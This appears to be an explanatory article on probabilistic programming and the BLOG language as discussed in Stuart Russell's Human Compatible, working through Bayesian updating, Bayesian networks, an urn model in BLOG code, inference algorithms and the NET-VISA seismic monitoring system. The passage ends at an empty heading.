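# Probabilistic programming and the BLOG language in Stuart Russell's case for safe AI

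## What probabilistic programming is, as Russell explains it in Human Compatible

Probabilistic programming is a way of describing an uncertain situation as a computer program. The programmer states what might happen and how likely each thing is, and a general algorithm computes what any given evidence implies. Appendix C of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) introduces the idea to general readers. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the book argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from them. Russell, his former student Brian Milch and others also developed BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a probabilistic programming language for situations in which nobody can list the objects in advance. How far such languages support the book's proposal depends on what they can do, which Russell explains starting with a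 single die.

### Possible worlds and evidence

A possible world is one complete way things might be. One roll of a die has six possible worlds, and a probability model gives each world a probability, in this case 1/6. The probabilities must add up to 1 but need not be equal. The chance of an even number is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds 2, 4 and 6, which is 1/2.

Suppose an oracle now reveals that the number is prime. That rules out 1, 4 and 6, leaving the worlds 2, 3 and 5. Their probabilities are scaled up to total 1 again, so each becomes 1/3. Since 2 is the only even number left, the probability of an even roll has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. The 1/2 is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the 1/3 is the posterior, the probability after it. Revising a prior into a posterior is called Bayesian updating, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes.

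The method also works when the informant, unlike an oracle, sometimes makes mistakes. One multiplies each world's probability by the chance of hearing that report in that world, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The die itself does not change during this update. *9.1 Probability*, a section of an online textbook, explains that a probability between 0 and 1 reflects an agent's ignorance of whether a statement is true and does not mean the statement is partly true.

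Assigning a probability to each possible world is easy when there are only six. With a hundred rolls there are 6 to the power of 100 worlds, too many for anyone to assign each one a number. For a fair die, we can instead calculate the probability of any sequence as a product of sixths, because the rolls are independent, meaning that no roll affects the chances for another. In most situations, though, the events aren't all independent, so we can't simply multiply their separate probabilities.

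### Bayesian networks

Russell's next example, on page 274, is a game of Monopoly against his son George. Russell is on Just Visiting, and George owns the yellow set, which lies 16, 17 and 19 squares ahead. George must decide whether to buy houses now or wait a turn. A player throws two dice, moves by their total, and goes again after a double, but a third double sends the piece to jail. Two dice cannot total more than 12, so Russell needs at least one double to reach a yellow square. A turn can involve up to six dice, which makes thousands of worlds, and the throws are no longer independent, because the second happens only if the first is a double.

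A Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, is a diagram for cases like this. It has a node for each variable, with arrows running into it from the variables it directly depends on. Each node also has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of a possible world is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

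In the Monopoly network, the first two dice have arrows to a node called Doubles12, which is true with probability 1 if they match and false otherwise. Doubles12 has arrows to the third and fourth dice. If it is false, they take the value 0, meaning that there is no second throw. The world in which Russell throws 4-4 and then 5-4, for a total of 17, has probability 1/1,296, because the four dice contribute 1/6 each and everything else follows with certainty. A person has to supply only the six probabilities for each of six dice, thirty-six in all.

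Standard algorithms can then answer any question about the network, given any evidence. This is called inference, which means computing the posterior probability of an answer from a model and evidence. The chance that Russell lands on the yellow set is 3.88 percent, so George can wait. One can check this by imagining that the players always throw all six dice and ignore the ones they don't need. Of the 46,656 equally likely results, 1,810 put the piece on a yellow square.

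If we also know that the second throw is a double three, the chance rises to 36.1 percent. A second throw happens only if the first was a double, and the six doubles are equally likely. After the double three adds 6, the piece is therefore 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 squares from its start. From 8, it needs a total of 8, 9 or 11 on the third throw. Eleven of the 36 combinations of two dice give one of those totals, but one of them is 4-4, a third double, which means jail, so ten remain. The other rows follow in the same way.

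| First throw | Squares from start after the double three | Third throws, out of 36, that count as landing on yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2-2 | 10 | 14 |
| 3-3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4-4 | 14 | 6 |
| 5-5 | 16 | 36 |
| 6-6 | 18 | 0 |

The 5-5 row gets all 36 because the piece is already on a yellow square. From 18, the only yellow square ahead is one step away, and two dice cannot total 1. The average over the six rows is 78/216, or 36.1 percent.

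Inference can also run from effect to cause. Before the turn, the chance that Russell will throw three times is 2.78 percent (1 in 36). Given that he lands on yellow, it is 20.44 percent, since 370 of the 1,810 successful results include a third throw. Both figures come from the same model, with no separate rule for reasoning backwards from the square to the dice.

### Rules about objects, and doubt about which objects there are

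Russell objects on page 277 that these networks cannot express general knowledge. A network for a whole game of Monopoly would have to repeat the same rules for every player, every square and every move, so nobody could draw it by hand. In practice, an engineer writes a program in an ordinary language such as C++ to generate the pieces and join them together. This works for one problem, but an expert has to write new code for the next.

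The weakness comes from propositional logic, whose basic units are whole statements that are either true or false. First-order logic is a formal language that can state a rule about all objects of some kind and the relations between them. In a review article, *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), Russell writes that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic.

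First-order rules can include probabilities. In Russell's example on page 278, any child whose parents both have blood type AB has a 0.5 probability of being type AB too. (Each parent passes on either A or B with equal chance, and half of the combinations contain one of each.) Given a list of people and their parents, a computer can use rules like this to build the network that an engineer would otherwise have to program.

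Russell points out that two new kinds of uncertainty arise once a model includes objects. Existence uncertainty is not knowing which objects there are, or how many. A visitor who opens a hotel window and sees the basilica of Sacré-Cœur learns of a new object with near certainty, whereas a gentle rumble may come from an earthquake or a passing subway train. Identity uncertainty is not knowing whether two observations are of the same object. A commuter may ride the same physical train hundreds of times without realizing it. Russell says he is "fairly sure there were two" research assistants in his group who had the same first and last names, looked very alike and worked on closely related topics.

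The two kinds of doubt often occur together. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives the example of working out how many children Bill has, given only that he is William's father and Junior's father. An ordinary database would return two, because it relies on the assumptions that different names refer to different people and that nobody is missing from its records. Without those assumptions, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards, since "Junior" may be William's nickname and Bill may have other children. A probability model that allows for both kinds of doubt is called an open-universe model.

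### Probabilistic programming languages

On page 279 Russell describes probabilistic programming as the combination of probability theory with an expressive formal language. A probabilistic programming language, or PPL, is a language for writing probability models, with general algorithms for answering questions about them. Researchers have built several dozen. Many get their expressive power from ordinary programming languages rather than first-order logic, and it is less obvious how a program in one of these PPLs can model anything.

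Russell's 2015 article has the clearer account. It starts with a program that makes random choices and considers all the ways the program could run, instead of running it to get a result. Each complete run is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the random choices made along the way. Evidence fixes some feature of the run. Russell's example is a short program that rolls three dice. Of the 216 possible runs, 21 have a sum of 13, and the second die is even in 12 of those. If the sum is fixed at 13, the chance that the second die is even is therefore 12/21, or about 57 percent, compared with a prior of 50 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the single die, except that a program now generates the worlds. Because different runs can create different objects, *Unifying Logic and Probability* describes PPLs in general as having "an open-universe flavor".

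The notes to Appendix C trace the idea to one "basic paper", *Effective Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Programs* by Koller, McAllester and Pfeffer (1997). Koller and colleagues treated a program with random choices as a probability distribution over a possibly infinite set of objects, and gave an exact algorithm for computing conditional probabilities. The algorithm finishes only if every possible run of the program finishes, counting only the steps needed for the output. In an email of January 1999, McAllester wrote that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether a probability is greater than, say, 1/2, but that theirs runs in reasonable time for certain interesting classes of program.

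In Appendix C, Russell makes probabilistic programming sound easy: you express what you know in a probabilistic programming language, add the data and run the algorithm. This describes the division of labor fairly, and the applications he lists are real. They include Microsoft's TrueSkill system for rating video game players and the seismic monitoring of the nuclear test ban. But he leaves out the difficulty of the last step, inference, which he counts among the field's "major bottlenecks" in his 2015 article for other computer scientists.

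### Keeping track of what an agent cannot see

In most board games the player can see everything that matters, but this is rare elsewhere, which is why a machine needs to reason about probabilities. Russell's example, on pages 281 and 282, is a car crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 24, 2017. A self-driving Volvo was heading south toward an intersection as the light turned yellow. Cars stood still in the two lanes beside it, but its own lane was clear and it kept its speed. A Honda turning left came out from behind the stopped cars, and the two collided.

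The Honda was hidden from the Volvo, but there were clues. The traffic in the other lanes had stopped although the light was still green. The cars at the front were not inching into the intersection, and their brake lights were on. Russell's point is that these clues don't have to prove that somebody is turning left behind the queue, because even a small probability is reason enough to slow down. If, to use invented figures, a hidden car is turning at one such intersection in a hundred, and drivers hold back in this way ten times as often when there is one, then the clues raise the probability from 1 percent to about 9 percent. That is enough to justify slowing down, which takes only a few seconds.

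What happened in the real car is less clear. The Volvo belonged to Uber and was doing 38 miles per hour where the limit was 40, according to Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017). The Uber employee behind the wheel told police that the line of traffic had created a blind spot and left no time to react. Police cited the Honda's driver for failing to yield and did not fault the Volvo. As Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Safety Driver* points out, the police report has no details of how the software may have tried to avoid the crash, and Uber would not say whether it had shared its sensor data with investigators. So Russell's example is sound as an account of what a careful driver could have inferred. It is not evidence that the software lacked the ability, and the human in the driver's seat did not see the Honda in time either. (This was not the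 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, which Russell discusses on page 57.)

Russell argues that an agent should base its decisions on its belief state, meaning everything it currently knows about the world, however uncertain, and not only on what its sensors register at that moment. It keeps the belief state current by Bayesian updating in two steps, which Russell illustrates with a robot trying to go through a door. The robot first commands its wheels to move 1.5 meters forward and predicts where it will end up. Because the wheels are old and wobbly, the prediction is spread over a wide area, and the robot might well crash if it went on from there. It then takes a sonar reading, which puts it about 70 centimeters from the left doorpost and 85 from the right, and combines the reading with the prediction to get a sharper estimate of its position. In this example the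 door certainly exists, whereas the Volvo had to allow for a car that might not. That is existence uncertainty, although Russell does not use the term for the crash.

### Where Russell names the language

In Appendix C, Russell writes only of PPLs and does not name BLOG. The appendix does not mention human preferences either, so it makes no connection to assistance games, his formal setting for a machine that must serve a person whose preferences it has to learn. The main text mentions BLOG once, on page 54. In a short history of reasoning under uncertainty, Russell writes that first-order logic has probabilistic cousins, "including Bayesian logic and a wide variety of probabilistic programming languages". The index of *Human Compatible* lists no other page for Bayesian logic.

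In note 58, attached to the phrase "Bayesian logic", Russell refers the reader to *Unifying Logic and Probability* for a fairly nontechnical description and adds that the paper draws heavily on Milch's PhD research. That 2015 article connects the phrase to the language, which Russell introduces there as "Bayesian logic or BLOG". The book and the article classify the language a little differently. On page 54 of the book, Russell mentions Bayesian logic alongside the PPLs, as if it were something else, while in the article he says that one can view BLOG as a PPL of a "declarative, relational" kind.

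## How BLOG describes a world whose objects are unknown

Milch and Marthi introduced the language in *BLOG* (2005) with Russell, David Sontag, Daniel Ong and Andrey Kolobov. Languages that combined probabilities with rules about objects already existed, but most of them needed a complete list of the objects. *First-Order Probabilistic Languages* (Milch and Russell, 2007) describes a partial workaround, which was to add a property called Exists. The modeler then had to list every object that might exist and make sure that those that did not exist affected nothing else. Two other languages went further. Probabilistic relational models covered several kinds of uncertainty about which objects there are, but had no single notation for all of them. Multi-entity Bayesian networks had a consistent notation but still required a list of every object that might exist.

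Languages such as Markov logic, which attach numerical weights to logical rules, had a different problem. Suppose that 20 percent of researchers are brilliant, and that a conference accepts 80 percent of papers by brilliant researchers and 30 percent of the rest. Milch and Russell give weights that reproduce these figures when each researcher has written one paper. The weights then add up to 0.2 for a brilliant author and 0.8 for any other. But the rule applies once per paper, so for someone with two papers these totals are squared, to 0.04 and 0.64. The chance that this person is brilliant falls to about 6 percent, before anyone knows whether the conference accepted either paper. Training the weights on researchers with varying numbers of papers can reduce the problem. BLOG avoids it by using conditional probabilities, as a Bayesian network does.

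### An urn with an unknown number of balls

The standard example is an urn that holds an unknown number of balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and draws again. The program below is a small variant of a test program from *Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016). It uses BLOG's current notation, which has changed considerably since the first version, according to the language reference.

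```
type Color; type Ball; type Draw;
distinct Color Blue, Green;
distinct Draw First, Second;
#Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 2);
random Color paint(Ball b) ~ Categorical({Blue -> 0.5, Green -> 0.5});
random Ball picked(Draw d) ~ UniformChoice({b for Ball b});
obs paint(picked(First)) = Blue;
obs paint(picked(Second)) = Blue;
query size({b for Ball b});
query picked(First) == picked(Second);
```

The first line declares three types of object. The next two lines name the two colors and two draws that exist in every possible world. They name no balls, because nobody knows how many there are.

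The fourth line is a number statement, which is how a BLOG program expresses existence uncertainty. The # sign stands for "the number of" and the ~ sign for "has this probability distribution", so the line means that the urn holds one ball or two with equal probability.

The next two lines define random functions, whose values depend on chance. The function `paint` gives each ball a color, and `picked` gives each draw a ball, with every ball equally likely, however many there are. Two draws can have the same ball as their value, so the model can represent identity uncertainty. In Markov logic and several other languages, only true-or-false statements can be uncertain, so a modeler would need a separate variable for every pairing of a draw with a ball, plus a rule that exactly one of them is true for each draw.

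The two lines that start with `obs` record the evidence that both draws were blue. The last two lines are queries about how many balls there are and whether both draws picked the same one.

With one ball there are two possible worlds, one for each color, and each has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With two balls there are four ways to color them and four possible outcomes for the two draws. That makes sixteen worlds, each with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32.

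The evidence leaves one world with a single ball, which has probability 8/32, and six worlds with two balls, which have a total probability of 6/32. In four of the two-ball worlds, both balls are blue. In the other two, only one ball is blue and both draws picked it. The chance that the urn holds a single ball is therefore 8/14, or 4/7, compared with a prior of 1/2. Both draws picked the same ball in the one-ball world and in four of the two-ball worlds, so the chance that they did is 12/14, or 6/7, compared with a prior of 3/4.

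If one draw is blue and the other green, there must be two balls, since one ball cannot have both colors. This certainty depends on perfect eyesight. In the 2005 version of the example, as Ferris, in *BLOG*, a set of class slides on the original paper, explains, each color reading is wrong 20 percent of the time. To allow for this, one adds a random function for the color that the observer sees, and makes the observations about that function instead:

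```
random Color seen(Draw d) ~
  if paint(picked(d)) == Blue then Categorical({Blue -> 0.8, Green -> 0.2})
  else Categorical({Blue -> 0.2, Green -> 0.8});
```

If both draws picked the same ball, the readings differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a chance of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the draws picked different balls, the readings differ half the time. The chance of two different readings is therefore 0.32 with one ball in the urn, and 0.41 with two balls, the average of 0.32 and 0.5. The posterior probability of two balls is 0.41/(0.32 + 0.41), or about 56 percent, which is only slightly above the prior of 50 percent. If the readings were free of error, it would be 100 percent.

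### One program, one probability distribution

A BLOG program describes a process that generates possible worlds. Some steps add objects to the world, and others set the value of a function for particular objects. An ordinary Bayesian network has only the second kind of step. As in Russell's three-dice program, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of the choices that generate it.

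Even a short program can allow a huge number of worlds. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell models burglar alarms in an area with one to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each. A region may or may not have an earthquake, and each house may or may not have a burglary and a ringing alarm. One region has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possible states, so the total is 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds. Each object has a record of its origin, such as "third house in the second region". Because of these records, only one sequence of choices can lead to any given world, so its probability can be calculated without adding up the probabilities of different sequences.

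Milch and colleagues state their central theorem in their 2005 abstract: a BLOG program that meets certain acyclicity conditions specifies exactly one probability distribution over possible worlds. Older logics of probability often lacked this property. For example, many different distributions fit the statement that each researcher has a 30 percent chance of being brilliant, and they can assign different probabilities to other events.

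The conditions exclude circular dependence, such as a ball's color depending on which draws pick it while the draws depend on its color. They also exclude chains of dependence that go back forever. A circle is allowed if its links can never all be active in the same world. In a model of scientific citations, for example, the text of a citation depends on the title of publication 7 only in worlds where it cites publication 7. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the conditions hold, but any program that passes certain easy tests is guaranteed to meet them. Russell refers readers to Milch's PhD thesis for the full definitions.

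The theorem did not originally cover quantities that are partly discrete and partly continuous, although programmers could write them in BLOG. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed what could go wrong. Suppose a student is equally likely to come from the United States, where grade averages run from 0 to 4, or from India, where they run from 0 to 10. In each country, 1 percent of students have exactly the top mark, and the others' averages are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A student with an average of exactly 4 must be American, because 1 percent of American students have that average, while an Indian student has zero chance of having any particular average below 10.

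BLOG's standard algorithm gave the opposite answer. It assigned the United States a weight of 0.01, which is a probability, and India a weight of 0.99/10 = 0.099, which is a probability density (probability per grade point). It treated the two numbers as directly comparable and so computed a 91 percent chance that the student was Indian. The semantics of Church and several other languages rested on the same assumption. The problem also affects sensors with a maximum reading, such as a radar that reports its range limit whenever an aircraft is farther away.

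The new algorithm counts how many densities went into each sample's weight and keeps only the samples with the fewest. Wu and colleagues proved that its answers converge to the correct ones. They also proved a broader uniqueness theorem, which covers mixed quantities and requires only that no chain of dependence goes back forever.

### How BLOG computes answers

In the 2005 version of the urn, the number of balls follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6 and has no upper limit, so nobody can list all the possible worlds. BLOG's algorithms for such models rely on random sampling. BLOG gained an exact method in 2008, but according to that year's release notes for BLOG 0.3, it worked only for programs without number statements.

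The simplest sampling method is to run the program many times, discard each run that contradicts the evidence, and count how often the answer is yes in the remaining runs. Ferris describes this as "very slow", since it may waste most of the runs. Likelihood weighting wastes fewer. It chooses the unobserved values at random, keeps the observed ones fixed, and weights each run by the probability of the evidence in that run. Suppose the readings are blue and then green. A run in which the first draw picks a blue ball and the second a green one has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both draws pick the blue ball, the weight is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The estimated chance of two balls is the total weight of the two-ball runs divided by the total weight of all runs.

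Likelihood weighting with 10,000 samples is the default method in BLOG's *User's Manual*. It works poorly with a lot of evidence, because hardly any random run fits all of it and a few runs get nearly all the weight.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible worlds instead. It starts in a world that fits the evidence and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as a different ball for the second draw. The chance of accepting the change depends mainly on how probable the new world is compared with the old one. In the long run, the share of steps in which a statement is true approaches its posterior probability.

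*General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2012, first presented in 2006) applies this method to citation matching. Different papers cite the same publication with different abbreviations and typing errors, and a computer has to work out which citations refer to the same one. In 2002, CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, credited Russell and his co-author Norvig with more than 120 distinct books. In the BLOG program for this task, the publications correspond to the balls in the urn, each citation to a draw, and the text of the citation to the unreliable color reading.

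A full possible world includes titles and authors for publications that nobody cites. Generating these details would waste time, and in a model that follows aircraft without a time limit, the computer would never finish describing one world. Milch and Russell's walk therefore moves between partial worlds, which specify only the values that bear on the evidence and the query. If the urn holds twenty balls and there are two draws, a partial world gives the colors of at most two balls. Milch and Russell proved that the answers still converge on the correct ones if the walk can reach every partial world, each partial world settles the query, and every full world that fits the evidence belongs to exactly one partial world.

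BLOG was tested on four sets of citations. The table gives the percentage of publications for which each method found exactly the right group of citations. The figures for the last three methods are averages over a run. The Java program used almost the same model as BLOG, and the Lisp program was an earlier system from 2003.

| Set | Citations | CiteSeer's phrase matching | BLOG | Hand-written Java | Hand-written Lisp |
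|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 349 | 94 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 97 |
| Reinforcement | 406 | 79 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 94 |
| Reasoning | 514 | 86 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 96 |
| Constraint | 295 | 89 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 93 |

BLOG did better than phrase matching on three of the four sets. It did about as well as the Java program but took about five times as long. The Lisp program did best because it had better models of names and citation formats, and better rules for proposing changes. In his 2015 article, Russell writes that a version of the citation model had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's. That fits the Lisp results, but BLOG's gains were much smaller. The BLOG system also wasn't fully general, since Milch and Russell had to write citation-specific Java code to propose splitting or merging groups.

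Without such custom code, BLOG proposed new values without using the evidence that depended on them, so it rejected many proposals. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012), which dates from 2010, adapted a method called Gibbs sampling to solve this. The method weights each possible value of a variable by how well it fits everything connected to that variable, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and never rejects the result.

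The difficulty was that changing one variable's value can change which other variables exist. If an aircraft on the radar turns out to be a helicopter, the model needs a variable for its rotor length, which a fixed-wing plane does not have. The new algorithm keeps only the variables that exist whichever value is chosen, builds a separate partial world for each possible value, and then chooses among those worlds. It works only for variables with a finite number of values.

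Arora and colleagues tested the method on three models. On a medical network of 37 variables, its estimates varied less after two seconds than the older BLOG engine's did after 40. On the radar model, it reached the right answer in less than a second, while the older engine was still far off after 30. On a version of the urn model where the balls had weights instead of colors, all the improvement came from compiling the program into faster code, because weight is continuous.

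The Swift compiler of 2016 went further by turning the BLOG program and the chosen algorithm into a single piece of C++ code, which computes only the values it needs. The older engine went back to the BLOG program at every step of every sample. The table shows how many seconds different systems took to draw one million samples by likelihood weighting. Figaro, like Church, is a probabilistic programming language.

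| Test model | Church | Figaro | BLOG | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | 9.6 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 0.04 |
| Hurricane | 22.9 | 24.7 | 11.9 | 0.08 |
| Urn with up to 20 balls, 10 draws | 179 | 176 | 189 | 0.54 |
| TrueSkill player ratings | 57.4 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 0.24 |
| Data points in four clusters | 1,627 | 997 | 998 | 6.8 |
| Data points in an unknown number of clusters | 1,038 | 235 | 261 | 1.1 |

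Wu and colleagues report that Swift was between 12 and 326 times as fast as its quickest competitor across all the algorithms they tested, with the largest gain on the urn model. Most of the test models were simplified so that the slower systems could finish. The figures measure time per sample, so a problem that needs a billion samples because the random walk moves too slowly between plausible worlds still needs a billion with Swift.

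A year before Swift, Russell had written that general-purpose inference for BLOG and similar languages "remains too slow", and that most real applications needed custom code to guide the sampling. A reply in *Communications of the ACM* objected that researchers had developed many efficient algorithms for logical probabilistic models, and cited Markov logic. But Milch and Russell do not include Markov logic in their list of languages with unknown objects built in. Fast algorithms for worlds with a known list of objects do not solve the harder problem Russell was describing, which is inference when the objects are unknown.

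The same algorithms can learn the numbers in a program. If nobody knows how often the observer misreads a color, the modeler can make the error rate a random variable with a prior, and the observations will update it along with the other unknowns. Inventing a new function or type of object is much harder, and in BLOG a person has to do it. In 2007 Milch and Russell listed automating this step as an open problem. Their example was a system that finds recurring words at the end of citations and introduces the concept of a conference.

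### BLOG and Church

Church, which Noah Goodman and others introduced in 2008, follows the approach of Russell's three-dice program by adding random choices to an ordinary programming language, Scheme. A Church function that picks a color at random picks again each time the program calls it, so the same ball could be blue at one point in a run and green at another. To prevent this, the programmer wraps the function in `mem`, which stores the first result. In BLOG, a function has only one value for each object in any given world, so `paint(b)` always equals `paint(b)`.

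BLOG is convenient for asking how many objects there are, how they relate to each other, and whether two of them are the same. Russell's burglar alarm model needs two number statements in BLOG, while his Church version has to build the lists of regions and houses step by step. But Church gives the modeler the full resources of a programming language. Russell notes that Church attracted cognitive scientists, who saw it as a way to model complex forms of learning.

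The choice of language is mostly about convenience, since programs in other probabilistic languages can be converted into BLOG, according to Wu and colleagues. It can also affect speed. BLOG's engine tracks which values depend on which, so after a small change it recalculates only the probabilities that the change affects. Church's engine doesn't track these dependencies and may recalculate far more than necessary. On the urn with up to 20 balls and 10 draws, a million MCMC steps took 246 seconds in Church, 30 in BLOG and 0.4 with Swift.

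### Whether anyone still uses BLOG

There is little sign of recent work on BLOG. A copy of its download page lists the first release, version 0.1, in September 2005 and version 0.8 in June 2014. The Swift tests of 2016 used version 0.9.1. The BLOG users' mailing list contains five conversations, and the latest, from June 2017, is about a faulty start-up script for Windows. Wu and colleagues called the language "widely used" in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with so little activity on the mailing list. BLOG did have some users outside Russell's circle, including a group at the University of Lübeck that wrote its own inference engine for BLOG programs.

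## Probabilistic programs as an alternative to deep learning

BLOG has few users, but Russell presents NET-VISA, a system running in Vienna, as a success of probabilistic programming. NET-VISA detects earthquakes and explosions in readings from seismometers around the world. It belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for secret nuclear tests. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes the system, which grew out of a project that began in 2009.

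About 120 seismic stations report "arrivals" to Vienna. An arrival is a moment when the ground shakes more than usual, recorded with a time, a direction and a strength. As many as 90 percent are false. Software has to work out which arrivals came from the same event, and human analysts then correct the resulting list of events. The software in use in 2013, Global Association, grouped arrivals by rules of thumb and then looked for the location that best fitted their times. It missed nearly a third of the events in the size range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were not real.

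In *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, a thesis that Russell supervised, Arora classes NET-VISA as an open-universe model because it deals with two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows in advance how many seismic events there were (existence uncertainty), or whether a signal in Antarctica and another in Brazil came from the same event (identity uncertainty).

### What the model states

The first part of the model describes events. On average, 4.6 events of magnitude 2 or more occur each hour, and each extra point of magnitude makes them ten times rarer. The model places 99.9 percent of the probability for an event's location around the sites of past events. It spreads the other 0.1 percent evenly over the globe, so that an explosion in a quiet region remains possible.

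The second part of the model covers waves and their detection. An event sends out several types of waves, which travel by different paths and at different speeds. NET-VISA includes fourteen types. For each type and station, the chance of a detection depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The model calculates the arrival time by adding a travel time from standard tables to the time of the event, with a random error because the Earth's crust is uneven. Direction and strength also have random errors.

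The rest of the model describes noise. Each station has its own rate of false arrivals, and any arrival, true or false, can set off further ones as the shaking dies down. These further arrivals make up as many as half of the total. Arora and his co-authors found that if the model left them out, the program would infer events that never happened to explain them.

People supplied this structure, and the program estimated most of the numbers from two and a half months of past data. For a station with few records, the estimates are based partly on the average of the other stations.

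### From arrivals to events

NET-VISA searches for the most probable set of events and scores each candidate event. In an invented example, the odds against an event at a certain place and time are 10,000 to 1, and three stations have arrivals that fit it. Each station had a 0.9 chance of detecting such an event, and the measurements of each arrival are 50 times as probable for a wave from this event as for noise. Each arrival therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the event by 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the three together bring those odds to about 9 to 1.

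Now suppose a fourth station, which would detect such an event 95 percent of the time, recorded nothing. This multiplies the odds by 0.05, to about 0.46 to 1, so the program drops the event. Older methods typically ignore stations that detected nothing.

The search starts by treating every new arrival as noise. It then uses the direction and angle of each arrival to estimate where an event might have been, tries several points nearby, and adds the event with the best score. Next, it alternates between reassigning arrivals to whichever event explains them best and trying a hundred random changes to each event's place, time and size, keeping the best. Finally, it deletes any event whose score has fallen below 1.

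### How well it works

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data from March 2009 that they had kept out of the training set. The analysts' final list for that week, which served as the standard, has 832 events. The table shows the percentage of these events that each system found.

| Magnitude | Events | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0 | 88.9 |
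| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5 | 88.0 |
| Over 4 | 164 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9 | 83.8 |
| All | 832 | 69.7 | 88.5 |

NET-VISA missed 11.5 percent of the events, about 60 percent fewer than the 30.3 percent missed by the older system, Global Association, with no increase in false events. The gain was largest where evidence was scarce. When all the stations that detected an event lay to one side of it, NET-VISA found 77 percent of events and Global Association found 49 percent. NET-VISA had a small advantage because Global Association did not allow the network's auxiliary stations to start a new event.

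The CTBTO's data center also ran both systems side by side for three months in 2012, using its own rules for what counted as a match. Of 7,898 events in the reviewed list, Global Association found 5,921 and NET-VISA found 6,814, so NET-VISA missed 45 percent fewer. (The figure is 55 percent excluding 340 events for which neither system had enough arrivals.) About half of the events that each system reported had no match in the reviewed list, so NET-VISA did little to reduce the analysts' work of discarding events.

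Some of those unmatched events may have been real. In a 2019 talk, *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, Le Bras, Arora and colleagues compared the lists with 292 reference events from 2013. The analysts had found 126 of them, NET-VISA 135 and Global Association 99. NET-VISA's locations were off by an average of 98 kilometers, compared with 21 for the analysts' locations.

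### Its place in the treaty system today

In *Human Compatible*, Russell correctly writes that NET-VISA has been part of the treaty's verification regime since 2018, but for years it supplemented the old system, Global Association, rather than replacing it. *NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that NET-VISA began producing a second automatic list in July 2017, and that analysts have used this list alongside Global Association's since January 2018. *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) still described tests of a full configuration.

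In 2025, the CTBTO's working group on verification agreed that the analysts should start from NET-VISA's list (CTBTO, 2026). The CTBTO's annual report for that year describes the switch as an approved plan and gives no date on which it took effect.

The approved version estimates its probabilities from a longer record. NET-VISA used to retrain every week on about three months of data, and experts worried that a training error could disrupt operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors*, a 2025 conference poster by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a version that can train on ten years of data. The change was mainly meant to make the system more stable, but in an eight-week test the system's overlap with the analysts' list also rose slightly, from 0.770 to 0.780.

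### Did it need no new algorithms?

In Appendix C, Russell asks how to solve the monitoring problem with probabilistic programming. He writes that "we don't have to devise any new algorithms at all", though one might expect to need some very clever ones. By his account, NET-VISA is the result of writing down the geophysics in a probabilistic programming language.

The 2013 paper, which Russell co-wrote, does not fit this account. The search described above was built for seismology. Its first step, which turns an arrival into a possible location, depends on how the angle of a seismic wave changes with distance, and no general-purpose engine would have that relationship built in. Arora and colleagues say their search could easily be converted into a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, but was faster and more accurate than simple versions of that method. They do not mention a PPL. The system has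 kept this design. Shashkin and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic model with a separate "heuristic inference algorithm".

Three years later, Russell (2022) made a narrower claim in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, writing that the monitoring system "began life as a PPL model that took only a few minutes to write". That is plausible for a first sketch. In BLOG, the events would correspond to the balls in the urn and the arrivals to the draws, and a dozen or so lines could specify how the arrivals depend on the events. The finished system is far more elaborate, with separate detection probabilities for fourteen wave types at each station, a model of the dying tremors and a custom search. The first operational list came eight years after the project started.

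So NET-VISA is good evidence for one part of Russell's case, which is that an explicit probability model can beat a well-tuned collection of rules of thumb. It is weak evidence for general-purpose inference, since the people who built it wrote their own. And it tells us almost nothing about deep learning, because the system it beat was not a neural network. (NET-VISA also relies on older software to detect arrivals in the raw signal, the kind of job for which Russell himself recommends deep learning.)

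### The forecast of 2022

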